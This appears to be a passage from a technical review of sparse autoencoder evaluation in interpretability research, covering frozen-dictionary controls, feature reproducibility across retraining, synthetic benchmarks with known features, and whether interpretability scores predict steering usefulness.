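| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No frozen SAE equals the trained one on every measure. The soft-frozen SAE is as good at editing but worse at probing, while the SAE with a frozen decoder is as good at probing but worse at editing. Across two models and several layers, with three training runs each, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. It would be fairer to say that frozen SAEs "come close to" trained ones than that they "match" them. Some of the editing comparisons are also uninformative. On layer 19 of Gemma, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, so there was almost no advantage for freezing to remove.

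The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction at the limit of the constraint can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where *r* is the random starting direction and *u* is any direction at right angles to it. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in such a large space *r* is almost at right angles to any given concept. Training can therefore point *u* at the concept, which gives *d* a cosine similarity of up to 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a soft-frozen direction being able to reach a given concept exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is correct, but a partial match is much easier.

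A test with a stricter limit weakens this objection. When the team raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which cut the maximum contribution of the learned part *u* from 0.6 to 0.31, the sparse probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The team also noticed that ordinary SAEs come close to their final reconstruction accuracy after 5 percent of training, when most directions are still near their starting values. They suspect that much of what an SAE achieves comes from choosing well among nearly random directions.

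The frozen encoder is the most relevant variant for a match score, because such a score uses only the features' activations, and in both decoder variants the encoder can still learn when a feature should be active. The high interpretability score (0.87 in the abstract, 0.88 in the main text) came from the soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. But sparse probing still reached 0.64, which is 0.14 above guessing. The trained SAE was 0.22 above guessing, so random activation patterns can provide more than half of its advantage.

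Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among 73,728 features, some will be related to almost any concept. d'Aquin and Klochko's trees carry a similar risk because they choose among many properties for each feature, rather than among many features for each concept.

### What each control can rule out

A random network and a random dictionary test different steps between the input and a match, such as a feature matching "zinc binding" with an F1 of 0.7.

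| Change | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| randomise the network and train a new SAE | F1 stays near 0.7 | the match comes from the input or the network's design, not from what the network learned |
| randomise the network and train a new SAE | F1 falls | the match depends on what the network learned |
| keep the trained network and randomise the dictionary | F1 stays near 0.7 | training the SAE added little, though the network may represent zinc binding |
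| keep the trained network and randomise the dictionary | F1 falls | the SAE's training helped to isolate the concept |

A biologist can find out whether a protein model has learned about zinc by comparing it with a random network, but a researcher who claims that SAEs are better than other ways of extracting features needs to compare them with random dictionaries on the same trained network. The chess and protein scores were higher for trained networks than for random ones, but neither result shows that an SAE with a random encoder would have done worse on the trained network.

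Some knowledge-base scores have passed the second control when the comparison dictionaries were untrained. Klotz and colleagues report that, of the metrics they evaluated, only their annotation match and their image-editing score reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. Olson and colleagues found that random vectors almost never matched a WordNet group.

A wholly untrained dictionary can be a very weak baseline. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to examine predictions about clinical trials, notes that about half of random directions have a positive activation on any token. If any positive value counts as active, such a direction would be active on about half of all inputs, and its F1 for a concept present in 1 percent of them would be about 0.02. Dictionaries that enforce sparsity avoid this problem, but their random features still lack learned thresholds. A frozen encoder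 can be active as rarely as a trained one because its thresholds are learned.

Sparse probing results suggest that this stronger control could reproduce much of a knowledge-base score, but they don't settle the question. The concepts tested were broad categories of text, such as news topics, which many directions may partly reflect. A random direction is much less likely to identify the residues that bind zinc. Repeating the Swiss-Prot or bird comparison with a frozen encoder would test this directly. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions on the same data as any new SAE, repeating the runs where possible, and reporting the gap for each metric separately.

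### Features that reappear after retraining

Another check on the dictionary is to train it again from a different random start and see whether the same directions appear. A frozen decoder can't pass, because its directions change with each start. A soft-frozen decoder would also have difficulty, because even if two runs both moved a direction as far as possible towards the same concept, the resulting directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

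In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

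The stable features had higher auto-interpretability scores than the unstable ones, and about 4.5 times as many had perfect scores. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 percent of the descriptions of stable ones. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity.

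Finding the same feature again when an SAE is retrained supports the claim that the feature reflects something in the activations, but it doesn't test the feature's label. It also can't replace the comparison with a random network, since an SAE trained repeatedly on a random network might find the same single-token features each time.

A feature that doesn't reappear in another run may still reflect real structure in the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, taken together, span much the same part of the activation space in every run, though the runs seem to divide it up differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives a possible reason. If a network represents a concept such as colour as a curved surface instead of a single direction, an SAE has to cover the surface with several features, and there may be many equally good ways to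 do so. Each feature would then match the recorded concept poorly, even though the group represents it well.

Tests of whether features reappear across training runs also need a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity between runs with the similarity expected from random dictionaries. When computing power was limited, reconstruction could seem to have stopped improving while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5 percent of the random level.

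### Synthetic data with known features

These controls can't show how many of a network's real features an SAE has found, because nobody has a list of them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also generated artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and for each input they added up about 20 of them with random strengths. They gave each SAE the same number of features as there were directions, and the correct level of sparsity.

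When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any SAE feature. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 percent, mostly those that appeared most often. TopK did not keep this advantage in real language models, where its frozen versions again performed almost as well as fully trained ones.

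This test is severe because it has 32 directions for every dimension of the space. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger and less crowded set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of these features form hierarchies, so a "golden retriever" feature could be active only when the "dog" feature is. Some features also tend to occur together. The SAEs have 4,096 features, because a real SAE is also likely to have fewer features than the network it describes.

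The benchmark pairs each SAE feature with the true feature whose direction is closest and calculates the F1 score between their activations. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the correct answers averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained most of the information that the SAEs missed.

SAE features fall short of a perfect match here even though the labels are complete and correct and every concept is a single direction. An F1 of 0.8 against Swiss-Prot therefore doesn't imply that a fifth of the annotations are wrong or missing. The 0.88 also leaves out the true features that no SAE feature represents, which must make up at least three quarters of the total.

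SAEs that reconstructed their input better did not always match the true features better. The matching pursuit SAE selects its features one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits the part of the input not yet reconstructed. It explained the most variance but had low F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the true features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its F1 fell. They conclude that it was using accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild the input.

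Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use the benchmark to show that SAEs fail in familiar ways even when every feature in the data is a straight direction. This is their answer to the view that SAEs fail mainly because networks don't represent concepts as straight directions: curved concepts aren't needed to explain imperfect features. SAEs trained on real networks may still face both curved concepts and the problems seen in the benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also say they don't know how to set the number of features or the strength of their correlations to match a real model.

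### Interpretability and steering

A score that passes every control may still not identify the most useful features. Features are often used for steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and compared each SAE's auto-interpretability score with its usefulness for steering.

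A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 for whether it expressed the concept (*C*), followed the instruction (*I*) and was fluent (*F*). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score counts as 0, so a fluent text that ignores the concept earns nothing.

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering (Kendall's τ) was 0.30. In a random pair of the 90 SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if interpretability and steering were unrelated. The correlation was strongest (0.54) for SAEs with about 50 active features per token. At the least sparse settings, the correlations were slightly negative but consistent with zero.

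Many features have little effect on the output, so Wang and colleagues also selected features by their effect. They amplified one feature at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and kept the features with the largest changes. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. An SAE's interpretability no longer predicted how much it gained from this selection (τ = −0.07).

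The comparison doesn't quite support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant for the most effective features. It uses the percentage by which each SAE improved, and an SAE that starts with a low score can more easily make a large percentage gain. If the more interpretable SAEs started higher, as the first result suggests, this alone would lower the correlation. The study also compares average scores for whole SAEs, so it can't show whether an interpretable feature steers better than a less interpretable one in the same dictionary.

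Wang and colleagues scored written descriptions, not matches with a knowledge base. To run the same comparison on a protein model, one could rank features by their F1 with Swiss-Prot and measure how reliably each one adds the annotated site to generated sequences. Using a single dictionary would keep the SAE's design and sparsity constant. Including frozen-encoder features would show whether a good match predicts control only when the SAE has learned the feature.
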